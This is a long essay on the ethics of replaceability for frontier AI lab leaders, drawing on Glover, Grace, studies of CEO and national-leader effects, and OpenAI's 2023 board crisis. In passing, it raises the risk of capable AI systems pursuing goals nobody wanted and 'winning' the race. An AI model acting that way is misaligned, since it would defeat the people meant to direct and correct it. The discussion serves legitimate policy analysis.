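Jonathan Glover replied to Williams in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 1975). His main example is also a scientist who works on chemical weapons and says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he does not. Glover notes that this argument would also excuse a hired killer or the chief torturer of a brutal police force, since somebody is always willing to do those jobs. Yet he thinks the argument is very hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their results, as he mostly does.

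Glover is suspicious of refusals that serve mainly to keep the refuser's hands clean. He calls the idea behind them the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who said in his Nobel lecture that a courageous man may see the lie dominate the world, but not through him. Glover objects that other people usually suffer for this. If Jim refuses to shoot, nineteen people die who could have lived. He also thinks people confuse judging the person with judging the decision. Someone who refuses on principle may deserve admiration for honesty or for hating cruelty and still have made the wrong decision.

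An executive can fairly be accused of keeping his hands clean at other people's expense if his refusal makes things worse. But if the same harm follows whichever way he decides, his refusal hurts nobody. So perfect replaceability removes one reason against building a dangerous system but gives no reason to build it. He would need some other reason, such as profit or the belief that his own lab is more careful, and that belief amounts to denying premise 3.

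People often answer "someone else will do it" by asking what would happen if everyone thought that way. Glover doubts that this helps. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he says that a full description of the scientist's act must mention that an equally qualified person would take his place. If every scientist in that position took the job, the result would be no worse than if one did. Ignoring what others would do can produce terrible advice. For example, a state that gave up its weapons alone, because it would be good if every state did, might be destroyed.

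The same objection applies to a lab that pauses only because a general pause would be good. But that doesn't excuse everyone who goes ahead. Suppose two labs each have a model that can help design a deadly virus, and both release it on the same day. Each can truthfully say that its own restraint would have saved nobody. If responsibility depended only on the difference each lab made, neither would have done wrong, although together they caused a disaster they could have prevented. It is more reasonable to hold both responsible. A defender might reply that the two labs together can't make a decision the way one person can. That problem is serious for millions of voters, but much less serious for a few chief executives who can speak to one another.

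Fairness is another reason to do one's part. Lecture notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) point out that failing to do so may be unfair even when it burdens no one. A lab that kept racing during an agreed pause would be taking advantage of the others' caution, even if it were too far behind to affect the frontier. This objection is weaker before there is an agreement, because no lab yet has a part to do.

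### What a refusal changes besides the job

Glover's better answer to the weapons scientist is to count all the consequences of taking the job. A scientist who refuses can instead do useful research that the other applicant might never have done. His refusal may make colleagues think a little worse of weapons work, and his acceptance would make it a little more respectable. If he refuses, he can also campaign against such research without looking hypocritical. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he has to keep up a pretence, and the dishonesty may spread to the rest of his life.

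Glover admits that these effects may not settle the matter for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects. It would be different for somebody as famous as Bertrand Russell. Williams likewise accepts that an example can influence others if the act is public enough and the person has enough status, though he thinks George's case is not of this kind. The head of a frontier lab is much more like Russell than like George. Staff, investors, competitors and legislators would hear of a refusal and the reason for it.

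George could also do some good simply by being bad at his job, since the laboratory would make slower progress with him than with the keen chemist. An executive lacks this advantage, because a lab that trains weak models on purpose soon stops being a frontier lab. To stay at the frontier, he has to advance capabilities about as fast as a less scrupulous competitor would, and can do better only in the precautions he takes and in how he uses the results.

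Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, which leads more people to sell. A lab that shortens its safety tests can give rivals a reason to shorten theirs, which could start a race to the bottom. A lab that lengthens its tests might start a spiral in the other direction. Glover concedes that one rarely knows where a spiral begins or how fast it will go. An executive therefore cannot calculate this effect, but has no good reason to assume it is zero.

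Glover also considers effects too small to notice. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They feel uneasy about this, so when they return a week later, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit goes home satisfied that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that if a hundred acts together cause a perceptible harm, each of them causes a hundredth of it.

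A week's delay may be like one of those beans. If ten weeks would let safety researchers finish an important test, a lab that delays by one week contributes a tenth of something valuable, provided other labs contribute the rest. Glover is inclined to count a tiny effect as nothing when the other contributions will never come. This limits what a lone lab can achieve with a very short delay.

### From one job to a whole company

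Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, apply similar reasoning to careers. A person who takes a job usually displaces another applicant. The impact of taking the job is the difference between what that person and the other applicant would do in it, plus the difference between what they would do elsewhere. For a doctor, this can be much smaller than the total benefit to the patients they treat.

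Replaceability has been used to argue both for and against joining AI companies. One argument for joining is that the companies will exist anyway, and fewer of their staff will care about the dangers if worried people stay away. The reply is that the companies would also progress more slowly without those people. Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on the job. Someone who joins to influence a company should check from time to time whether they have any influence, and whether working there has changed their own views more than the company's conduct.

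Grace thinks people overrate the benefit of having someone who shares their values in a given job. The usual worry about AI is that very capable systems will pursue goals no one wanted, in which case the good intentions of whoever switches them on matter little. She adds that she would still give up a lot to be in the room. A chief executive has much more control than an employee over tests, releases and timing. But good intentions at the top are not enough if nobody knows how to make a system safe, so a leader who relies on "better us than them" has to show that his lab has precautions that work.

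### A belief that can make itself true

A leader's replaceability depends on what rivals will do, and those rivals are making the same calculation. When Elon Musk joined in because he thought AI was coming anyway, his company became one more competitor that other labs could cite for doing the same. By the delay formula, it has hardly moved the frontier, because its models trail so far behind, but it may have had a larger effect on what other leaders expected.

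Grace uses a simple game to show how much can depend on such expectations. Two players choose whether to build a weapon. Building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes all the other's goods, worth 10. In this ordinary arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which everyone loses 10. One player's expected payoffs are now as follows.

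| | The other builds | The other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | −6 | −1 |
| Refrains | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so this is another stag hunt, and cooperating takes a lot of trust. If q is the probability that the other player will build, the expected payoff is −1 − 5q for building and −10q for refraining, so building is better whenever q is above 20%. If two leaders each think there is a 25% chance that the other will build, both will build, and each will see the other's decision as proof that the suspicion was right.

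Grace says that the numbers are made up, and the result is sensitive to them. With the other numbers unchanged, building is always the better choice if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and never is if it is above 90%. Yudkowsky and Soares, on their If Anyone Builds It page, quote Amodei's estimate that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization is between 10% and 25%. That range would seem to put him in an ordinary arms race under the game's assumption that a catastrophe is no worse than losing to a rival. But if the chance is 10% and a leader considers a catastrophe more than eight times as bad as winning is good, it is best to refrain if the rival refrains and to build if the rival builds. Eight times is a modest figure for the collapse of civilization, so even a leader with Amodei's lower estimate could be in a game where the best choice depends on what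 they expect the rival to do.

The belief that others will build is self-fulfilling only if those others would hold back when they were confident that everyone else would. If a rival would build regardless, the belief is correct. A leader can test this by offering to stop if the others stop, since the offer doesn't bind the lab if they refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about executives who say that China would otherwise get there first, arguing that someone who thought the result was likely to be horrible whether their own lab or China got there first would at least raise the idea of a treaty. OpenAI's proposal for shared standards and Amodei's call for coordinated limits are partial steps towards such an offer.

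What leaders say in public matters too. Glover considers the objection that it would be disastrous if everyone reasoned as subtly about consequences as he does. The worry, according to notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), is that people would excuse terrible behaviour by claiming that they make no difference. Glover answers partly that intelligent people would notice a spiral and correct for it, and partly that the reasoning could be kept private in a few cases. AI executives, however, make this argument in public, and each time one of them says in an interview that somebody else will build it anyway, the others have another reason to expect a race.

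### Did people dismiss slowing down too quickly?

Grace wrote her 2022 essay because, in her experience, people who feared that AI might kill everyone were dismissing the idea of slowing it down without much thought. She found this odd, because the same people were willing to spend decades on the technical problem of making a superhuman system safe. She tentatively guessed that some slowdowns would work, though she did not claim that any particular one would. Her main point was that the subject deserved serious thought.

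She suspects that part of the trouble is that people tend to treat any nonzero force as unlimited. They count a temporary delay as no delay, and call a rule worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project. The delay formula supports her, since it gives delays ranging from zero to several months, depending on the gap and the spillovers.

Her strongest evidence is that the world often leaves valuable technologies alone, or develops them slowly, for reasons of safety or ethics. She cites human cloning, genetic engineering of people, nuclear energy and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. In the early days of genetic engineering, researchers organized a moratorium on their own experiments and then agreed on guidelines. Without any explicit agreement,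 countries have avoided editing the genes of babies, and China imprisoned a scientist who tried it.

These cases are good evidence against the view that whatever is technically possible and profitable will soon happen. They are weaker evidence about the effect of one leader's refusal, because in most of them the restraint came from a regulator, a profession or a widespread taboo. None involved a handful of companies a few weeks or months apart in development, each of which needed the product to raise money. The cases mainly cast doubt on premise 6, that nothing can hold all the labs to the same restraint.

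Some people who do not profit from AI also doubt that one lab's refusal would gain much time. Grace quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later, and that two years after the leading actor could do so, five others would be able to. Grace replies that a year or two is worth having because researchers would get more done, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020. She adds that a year gives humanity eight billion extra person-years, and people need to use only a tiny part of that well. Her reply is persuasive for a year, but a lab that is seven weeks ahead cannot cause a year's delay by itself unless its followers depend on it very heavily.

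Grace also disputes the assumption that a lab with a reckless rival should go faster. In one of her models, the rival works only on capabilities. If the lab switches from doing no safety work to doing only safety work, its chance of being first falls from 50% to zero. The model assumes that half of the lab's safety work helps the rival, that an AI built without any safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and that the rival would make somewhat worse use of success. Even so, the lab does best to put everything into safety, because giving the certain winner half the benefit of that work is worth more than an even chance of winning with no safety work. That conclusion depends on the rival using the research, and Grace's friends objected that nobody can count on that.

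Grace adds in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023) that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI itself. If all the leaders believed that, none of them would have a reason to race. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders of the danger would bring a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence. The employees who signed the 2026 petition said that no lab could slow down alone. Grace's guess is compatible with that, because the ten leaders would be slowing down together.

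## What do studies of leaders in business and government show?

Grace's guess that convincing ten people would slow the whole industry assumes that a lab's conduct depends on who runs it. There have been too few frontier labs and leadership changes to test this statistically. Economists and management scholars have tested it on companies, countries and sports teams, which have decades of records and thousands of leaders to compare. Their studies measure profits, share prices, company policies and economic growth, but not safety, so any conclusion about safety needs a further argument.

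All of these researchers face the problem that leaders are not assigned at random. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession and that coups are rarer when growth is good. A long-serving leader may therefore have a good record because good times kept him in office. Luck also makes a leader's effect hard to judge. After Jonathan Schwartz became chief executive of Sun Microsystems, its share price fell from $27 to $4. In *Leadership or luck?* (2021), Berry and Fowler ask whether leaders like him deserve the blame or merely held the job at a bad time.

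### Dividing up a company's profits

In 1972, Lieberson and O'Connor published the study that started this line of research. They analyzed the profit margins of 167 American companies in 13 industries from 1946 to 1965. Some of the variation came from good and bad years for the whole economy, some from differences between industries, and some from lasting differences between companies. They credited leaders only with variation that these three factors could not explain, which came to 14.5% of the total according to *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014).

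*Powerful CEOs* cites the study as an early source for the view that managers do not matter, while Thomas (1988) argued that it and its successors were compelling evidence that managers do matter. A share of variance is easy to underrate because it is a squared quantity. The square root of a 0.145 share is 0.38, so on these figures a leader one standard deviation better than average would raise the profit margin by 0.38 standard deviations.

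Later studies of American companies mostly attribute between 10% and 20% of the variation in company performance to the leader. *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) examined 1,015 companies over 60 years. The leader's share of the variation in profit margins rose from 4.1% in 1950–1969 to 16.2% in 1990–2009, and Quigley and Hambrick concluded that chief executives had come to matter more. But the industry's share fell from 38.7% to 3.7% over the same period. Of the variation not explained by year, industry or company, the leader accounted for about 25% in the early period and 27% in the late one. The leader's share of the total therefore rose mainly because this remaining variation grew, either because executives had gained more room to act or because profits had become more erratic.

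Estimates of how much leaders matter depend heavily on the method. Hambrick and Quigley think the usual method is unfair to leaders. It ranks Louis Gerstner, whom many people credit with saving IBM, as a poor chief executive. IBM's average over the whole period includes his own successful years, so the method attributes some of his achievement to the company. They preferred judging executives against the state of the company when they arrived and the performance of its peers. Fisher College of Business' *The CEO effect* reports that with this change, the leader's share of variation in return on assets reached 38.5%.

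### Shuffled leaders

Berry and Fowler argue that the usual method, which estimates a separate average for each leader, overstates the effect of leaders because those averages will fit almost any series of ups and downs. To demonstrate this, they took the mayors of large American cities and kept each mayor's length of service but shuffled the order in which they served, so the terms no longer matched who was in office. These fictitious terms still appeared to explain 61% of the variation in employment, and the real terms explained no more.

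Their test compares the real order of leaders with many shuffled ones. Suppose a company grows by 4%, 4% and 1% over three years, with leader A in charge for the first two years and leader B for the third. Each leader's average then matches the growth in their years exactly. If the order is shuffled so that B is assigned the first year and A the last two, A's average is 2.5%, which fits 4% and 1% poorly, and the leaders explain only a quarter of the variation. A single company could produce this pattern by chance, but if the real order fits better than the shuffled orders across hundreds of companies, the leaders probably made a difference.

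Berry and Fowler applied the test to nearly 600 large American companies from 1970 onwards. The real order of leaders did no better than chance on eight of nine outcomes, including investment, debt and return on assets. The exception was cash holdings, but nine independent tests at the usual threshold would produce at least one false positive about 37% of the time. The test would probably have detected leader effects as large as 15% of the variation, so the results cast doubt on the upper part of the usual range of estimates.

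Another way to separate the leader's influence from the company's is to follow people who change jobs. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tracked top managers from one company to another. If a manager borrows heavily at both, the borrowing probably reflects the manager's own preference. Bertrand and Schoar found that differences between managers explained a significant part of how companies invested, financed and organized themselves. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate this and mostly got weaker results. They then randomly assigned managers to companies where they had never worked, and these fictitious careers explained company policy about as well as the real ones. The original result may therefore be largely a statistical artefact, though Jarosiewicz and Ross add that a manager's style could show up in ways that financial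 accounts don't capture.

Berry and Fowler also warn against reading too much into their result. If boards choose only from a narrow group of competent people, chief executives will perform alike, even though a person chosen at random would do far worse. The replaceability argument requires only that people within this group perform alike, because it concerns the likely successor.

### When a leader leaves by accident

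Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, contested the idea that managers impose their own style by studying departures unrelated to company results. In American companies between 1990 and 2007, policies changed no more than usual after a departure that the company had not chosen. They changed more than usual after other departures, especially when the board probably had many candidates. Fee and colleagues infer that boards anticipate what a new chief executive will do. If so, a company changes course when its board wants it to, and its leader's influence depends partly on the board's.

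Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, found larger effects when they studied chief executives' hospital stays, using medical and company records for 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level. The effect for other senior managers was about half as large. The stress of running a struggling company might make a chief executive ill, so the researchers repeated the analysis with illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, and the result held. In an earlier version (2010), they also found that performance fell after the death of a chief executive or a member of their immediate family, but not after the death of a board member.

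This is good evidence that companies need somebody in charge, but weaker evidence that they need a particular person. A company whose chief executive is in hospital has not replaced them. It could suffer badly during the absence and still do just as well as before under a competent successor.

Share prices come closer to measuring how much difference a successor would make. When a chief executive dies, the share price should move by roughly the difference in value that investors expect between that person and the next one. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024) studied these reactions in *Good and Bad CEOs* and found that chief executives affect their company's value and that many reduce it. Shares tended to rise after old chief executives died. The reactions also predicted later changes in operating performance, so investors seem to have known which leaders were good.

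### Presidents and dictators

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, compared economic growth before and after the deaths of national leaders, using records from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. They excluded assassinations, since unrest can cause both an assassination and a slump, which left 57 deaths from illness or accident for which they could make the comparison. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death. Either change could be a coincidence, so Jones and Olken tested whether growth changes more around leaders' deaths than at other times.

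Let σ be the standard deviation of the random noise in annual growth. The average over T years before a death and the average over T years after it will differ by chance, with variance 2σ²/T. If leaders matter, a change of leader adds to this. Let θ be the extra growth from a leader one standard deviation better than average, and let ρ be the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. The variance is then

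2σ²/T + 2θ²(1 − ρ).

Jones and Olken found that the variance around deaths was 31% larger than noise alone would produce. The second term is therefore 0.31 times the first, which gives

θ = σ√(0.31 / (T(1 − ρ))).

In their data, σ was about 6 percentage points and T was 5 years. If successive leaders are no more alike than two leaders picked at random, ρ is 0 and θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which is a lot for an economy.

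According to this formula, a leader can be replaceable for two reasons. Either θ is close to 0, so that nobody in the post changes much, or ρ is close to 1, so that each leader resembles the last. The test can't distinguish the two cases because the likely successor produces the same growth in both. But if θ is large and ρ is close to 1, an unusual person who got the job could change a great deal.

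The effect was larger for autocrats, at 2.1 percentage points, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocracies, Jones and Olken found strong effects in regimes without political parties and none in regimes with them. Effects were also much stronger where there was no legislature. Constraints on power seem to explain at least part of the difference between autocrats and democratic leaders.

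Berry and Fowler's shuffling test gave nearly the same overall result with data going back to 1876. National leaders accounted for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries, and a leader one standard deviation above average again added about 1.5 percentage points to growth. They also found little sign of an effect in democracies. Easterly and Pennings, as reported by Berry and Fowler, estimate instead that leaders explain at least as much of the variation in growth in democracies as in autocracies.

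Berry and Fowler suggest that their finding could also arise because democracies choose good leaders more consistently. In that case, an unusual leader could achieve a lot but would rarely win office, whereas if constraints are the cause, such a leader would achieve little even after winning.

### Room to act

Management scholars make a similar point about constraints with the idea of managerial discretion, which Hambrick and Finkelstein introduced in 1987. It means how much room an executive has to act, which depends on the industry, the company and the executive. According to Hambrick and Quigley, executives can have less discretion when the company is tied to its existing factories and habits, when it feels pressure to follow standard practice, or when the previous chief executive still chairs the board. They also note that some executives lack the imagination or boldness to use the room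 they have.

Lieberson and O'Connor found that leaders mattered much more in soaps and toiletries, where companies compete through advertising, than in shipbuilding, and that leaders also mattered more in fast-growing industries. Other researchers found that leaders had much larger effects in the United States than in Japan. *Powerful CEOs* reports that, in one group of industries, share returns varied more when the chief executive had more power, so concentrated power seems to come with larger gains and larger losses.

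Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, offer a theory of why the setting matters. Managers have limited attention and focus it on what they already understand. In a complicated environment, this magnifies small differences in expertise, so two similar people may run a company very differently. A simple environment has the opposite effect.

### Who gets the job

Gautam Mukunda, then at Harvard Business School, developed a theory about how leaders are selected. *Why Most Leaders Are Replaceable (Even Thomas Jefferson)* (2013) reports that he listed American presidents from George Washington onwards and British prime ministers from 1830, noting how historians ranked them, how they got the job and how much political experience they already had. He calls leaders with long careers inside the system "filtered", because colleagues have had many chances to weed out anyone unusual,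 and outsiders "unfiltered". Mukunda predicts that filtered leaders will be competent and much like their nearest rivals for the post, while unfiltered ones can be brilliant or disastrous.

In Big Think's *Can Leaders Be Measured Like Baseball Players?*, Mukunda says that replacing a company's head with the runner-up usually changes little, but that leaders matter either "not at all or a huge amount". The Drucker Institute's *A Great Leader, Filtered Or Unfiltered* uses Jack Welch, the celebrated head of General Electric, as an example of the first kind. On Mukunda's theory, another executive would have done very similar things in his place.

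Mukunda's evidence is weaker than that of the statistical studies. Historians may give extreme rankings to leaders who lived through extreme events, whatever those leaders did. The business examples in *Beyond Politics*, a chapter of his book, are Albert Dunlap, who destroyed Sunbeam, and Jamie Dimon, who in Mukunda's view saved JPMorgan Chase. Picking famous successes and failures cannot show how often outsiders have large effects. Fortune's *Does experience really count for leaders* (2012) called the theory intriguing but warned readers not to expect clear answers. The theory's advantage is that it relies on a leader's career before taking office, so anyone can make the prediction in advance.

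Founders are a harder case because nobody promotes them through the ranks. But investors still select them, and a founder who openly planned to hold back would have had trouble raising the money for a frontier lab. The heads of the leading labs may therefore be unusual in many ways but similar in their willingness to race.

*How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment that randomly assigned each manager to several teams, which avoids the selection problem. Managers made a great difference to their teams' success, and people who wanted to be in charge did worse than managers chosen at random. Skill at economic decisions predicted performance, while demographic characteristics did not. Running a small team in an experiment is very different from running a company, but this is one of the few studies that assigned leaders at random.

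### Where the AI labs fit

Frontier labs have most of the features that go with large leader effects.

| Feature | Leader's effect | Evidence | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | Larger | Lieberson and O'Connor; Bennedsen and colleagues | All of them |
| Highly educated staff | Larger | Bennedsen and colleagues | All of them |
| Power in few hands | Larger | Bennedsen and colleagues; Jones and Olken for countries | Founders run OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, but Google's lab answers to a parent company |
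| Commodity product | Smaller | Lieberson and O'Connor | Partly, as users can barely tell rival chatbots apart |
| Leader who rose through the ranks | Smaller | Mukunda | Kavukcuoglu at Google DeepMind, but not the founders |

The study by Bennedsen and colleagues is the closest match to the AI labs, since the effects were largest in growing firms, in industries with educated staff, and in firms that a family controlled or that had no board. But INSEAD (2020) describes the Danish firms as small and medium-sized, while the AI labs belong to some of the most valuable companies in the world. Berry and Fowler found almost no effect at large American companies. Formal control can also be a poor guide to actual control. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within days.

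Strong competition doesn't by itself make leaders interchangeable. Berry and Fowler found their largest leader effects among coaches in American football, basketball, baseball and hockey, where rivalry is constant and owners can fire a coach at any time. Coaches differ in skill, but nearly all of them are trying to win, so these results don't show how long a lab leader who chose to compete less hard would survive.

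Berry and Fowler's figures on dismissals bear on premise 5, which assumes that poor results would soon threaten a leader's job. In professional American football, about 24% of coaches leave each year, and a season one standard deviation better lowers that chance by 13 percentage points. About 11% of chief executives leave each year, and an equally large improvement in operating return on assets lowers the chance by only 1.5 points. A lab that has to raise money repeatedly is probably less tolerant of poor results than an established company that lives on its profits, but the premise holds only if it is much less tolerant.

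These studies measure financial success, so a chief executive who delayed a profitable model to make it safer would count as a bad leader, and the share price might rise when that person left. Even if a study found no effect of leaders on profit, leaders could still affect safety. Two executives could earn the same return while one spent much more on precautions, and a study of profits would find no difference between them.

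Results for American state governors suggest that lab leaders are most likely to influence what they directly control. Berry and Fowler detected no effect of individual governors on income or employment in their states. But governors explained nearly a fifth of the variation in property crime and in the federal aid their states received, and they also affected how much revenue the states raised. These results hardly changed when Berry and Fowler removed the average difference between Democrats and Republicans. A governor directly controls the budget, but the state's economy depends on much else. Similarly, the head of a lab can decide how long a model stays in testing and how much computing power goes to safety research, but the lab's market share depends heavily on what its rivals do.

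## Can an AI lab's leader be removed, and what changes when one is?

The head of a lab controls its testing and budgets only while in the post. Under premise 5 of the replaceability argument, too much restraint would put that post at risk. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who was not restraining the company. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but employees and investors, who had no vote on the matter, forced his reinstatement within five days.

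### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose board controlled a for-profit arm. Three directors had recently left, and the six who remained were Altman, the chairman Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked at a policy research centre. The bylaws let a majority remove any director without warning. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but it was not feasible until most directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam".

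Around midday on Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman with five to ten minutes' notice. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned. Microsoft had little notice, although it held 49% of OpenAI's for-profit arm and licensed its technology, as Crouse reported in *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board* (2023).

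On Saturday 18 November, Microsoft and another investor, Thrive Capital, sought Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign and take him back, but missed the deadline. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's executives would have run the combined company. In *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Drew reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement". Sutskever, who opposed the merger, recalled that Anthropic then raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once.

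On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman negotiated at OpenAI's headquarters, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati meant to rehire them both, but the directors appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Two other people had reportedly turned down offers from the board, including Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI lab. Dozens of employees announced they were resigning.

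On Monday 20 November, Microsoft said it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. Of OpenAI's 770 employees, 745 (97%) signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned, and they wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Sutskever also signed it and apologized for his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides reached a deal, and Altman said that he was looking forward to returning with Nadella's support, according to DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023). OpenAI later confirmed that Murati would return to her old job and that the new board would consist of Bret Taylor, a former co-CEO of Salesforce, as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI names new initial board with Sam Altman as CEO*. Microsoft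 gained a non-voting observer on the board.

Altman did not regain his board seat at first, and he accepted an inquiry by outside lawyers. In March 2024 the lawyers concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI published no written report of the inquiry.

### What the directors objected to

The directors later explained themselves more fully. In May 2024 Toner said that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, as Hetzner reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). She also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. At the May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she described a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026).

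Sutskever confirmed at the same trial that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

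The accusations against Altman were less independent than the number of accusers suggests. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his 52-page memo came from Murati, and he had not checked her stories with the other people named in them. He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The trial did not settle who was right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Musk's suit had also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

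Safety was therefore one part of a dispute that was mainly about honesty and control, and Shear denied that a disagreement over safety had caused the dismissal. The episode is good evidence of who can overrule a board, but poor evidence of what would happen to a chief executive who slowed a lab down.

### Did people follow Altman or the company's course?

One explanation of the board's defeat is that nobody could replace Altman, because staff and investors followed him. Another is that nobody could change the company's course, because staff and investors wanted it to keep growing and defeated the directors who had put that at risk. These explanations have opposite implications for premise 5, since Altman could have slowed OpenAI down and kept his job under the first, but would have lost staff and investor support by doing so under the second.

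Shear said he wanted to keep commercializing OpenAI's technology, as Altman had, but the staff still rejected him. This seems to suggest that they were loyal to Altman personally. But they also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal endangered a share sale that Thrive was about to lead, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Employees with no loyalty to Altman could still have wanted him back because the buyers did.

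Two of the people who helped to bring Altman back plainly distrusted him. Murati had supplied the evidence against him and then worked for his return. Sutskever had wanted him dismissed, and testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Both seem to have accepted Altman's return in order to keep OpenAI together. Me-too loyalty is therefore an unlikely explanation for why the people at the top supported him, though their motives are little evidence of why the other 700 or so did.

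The 97% figure probably overstates how devoted those employees were to Altman. Toner later said that many of them feared retaliation if they did not support him, and a threat to resign carries little risk when another employer has a job waiting. The staff might also have accepted a familiar insider who wanted the job, since few people left while Murati was in charge and the revolt grew after the directors chose an outsider over her. But Murati led the company for only about two days and spent them trying to reinstate Altman.

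Signature times and share records could help to decide between the explanations. The times would show how many people signed before they knew of Microsoft's offer, and the share records would show whether employees with a lot of shares to sell signed more readily than recent recruits with none. The best evidence would come from a case in which a popular chief executive proposed a long slowdown that cost the staff money. Altman paused some training in 2026 and kept his post, but the pause was short and followed a security failure.

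The crisis offers unusually direct evidence on whether rivals would replace a lab that closed. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that this could be consistent with the company's mission. But most of the staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, which already had a licence to the technology. Closing the lab would have ended the nonprofit's control over the work, but the gap in the delay formula would have been very small.

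In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argues that technical staff hold more power at the labs than chief executives do. He reports an expert's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to build a leading model, so a lab can hardly do without them. That number has presumably grown since he published the essay in early 2025. He concedes that leaders still control the budgets, and that people who resign are replaced, often by others with similar ideas. If he is right, staff could protect a cautious leader as well as a commercial one, and the employees' petition of July 2026 suggests that some of them would want to.

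### Who can overrule the head of each lab

OpenAI has changed its structure since the crisis but has kept a nonprofit in charge. The business is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each own roughly a quarter of it, but only the foundation appoints the board, as Pritchard explains in *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026). The foundation's holdings in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

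The foundation can therefore replace the directors, who can dismiss Altman. The two bodies are not very separate, since Taylor chaired both at the time of the trial, according to ABC7 News. Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, so he has no shareholder votes to protect his position and depends on the same support that saved him in 2023. He now regrets not having a stake, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*, while Brockman's was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026.

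Anthropic divides control between its seven founders and a Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. The trust, designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic says it created the trust because the law allows directors of a public benefit corporation to consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public.

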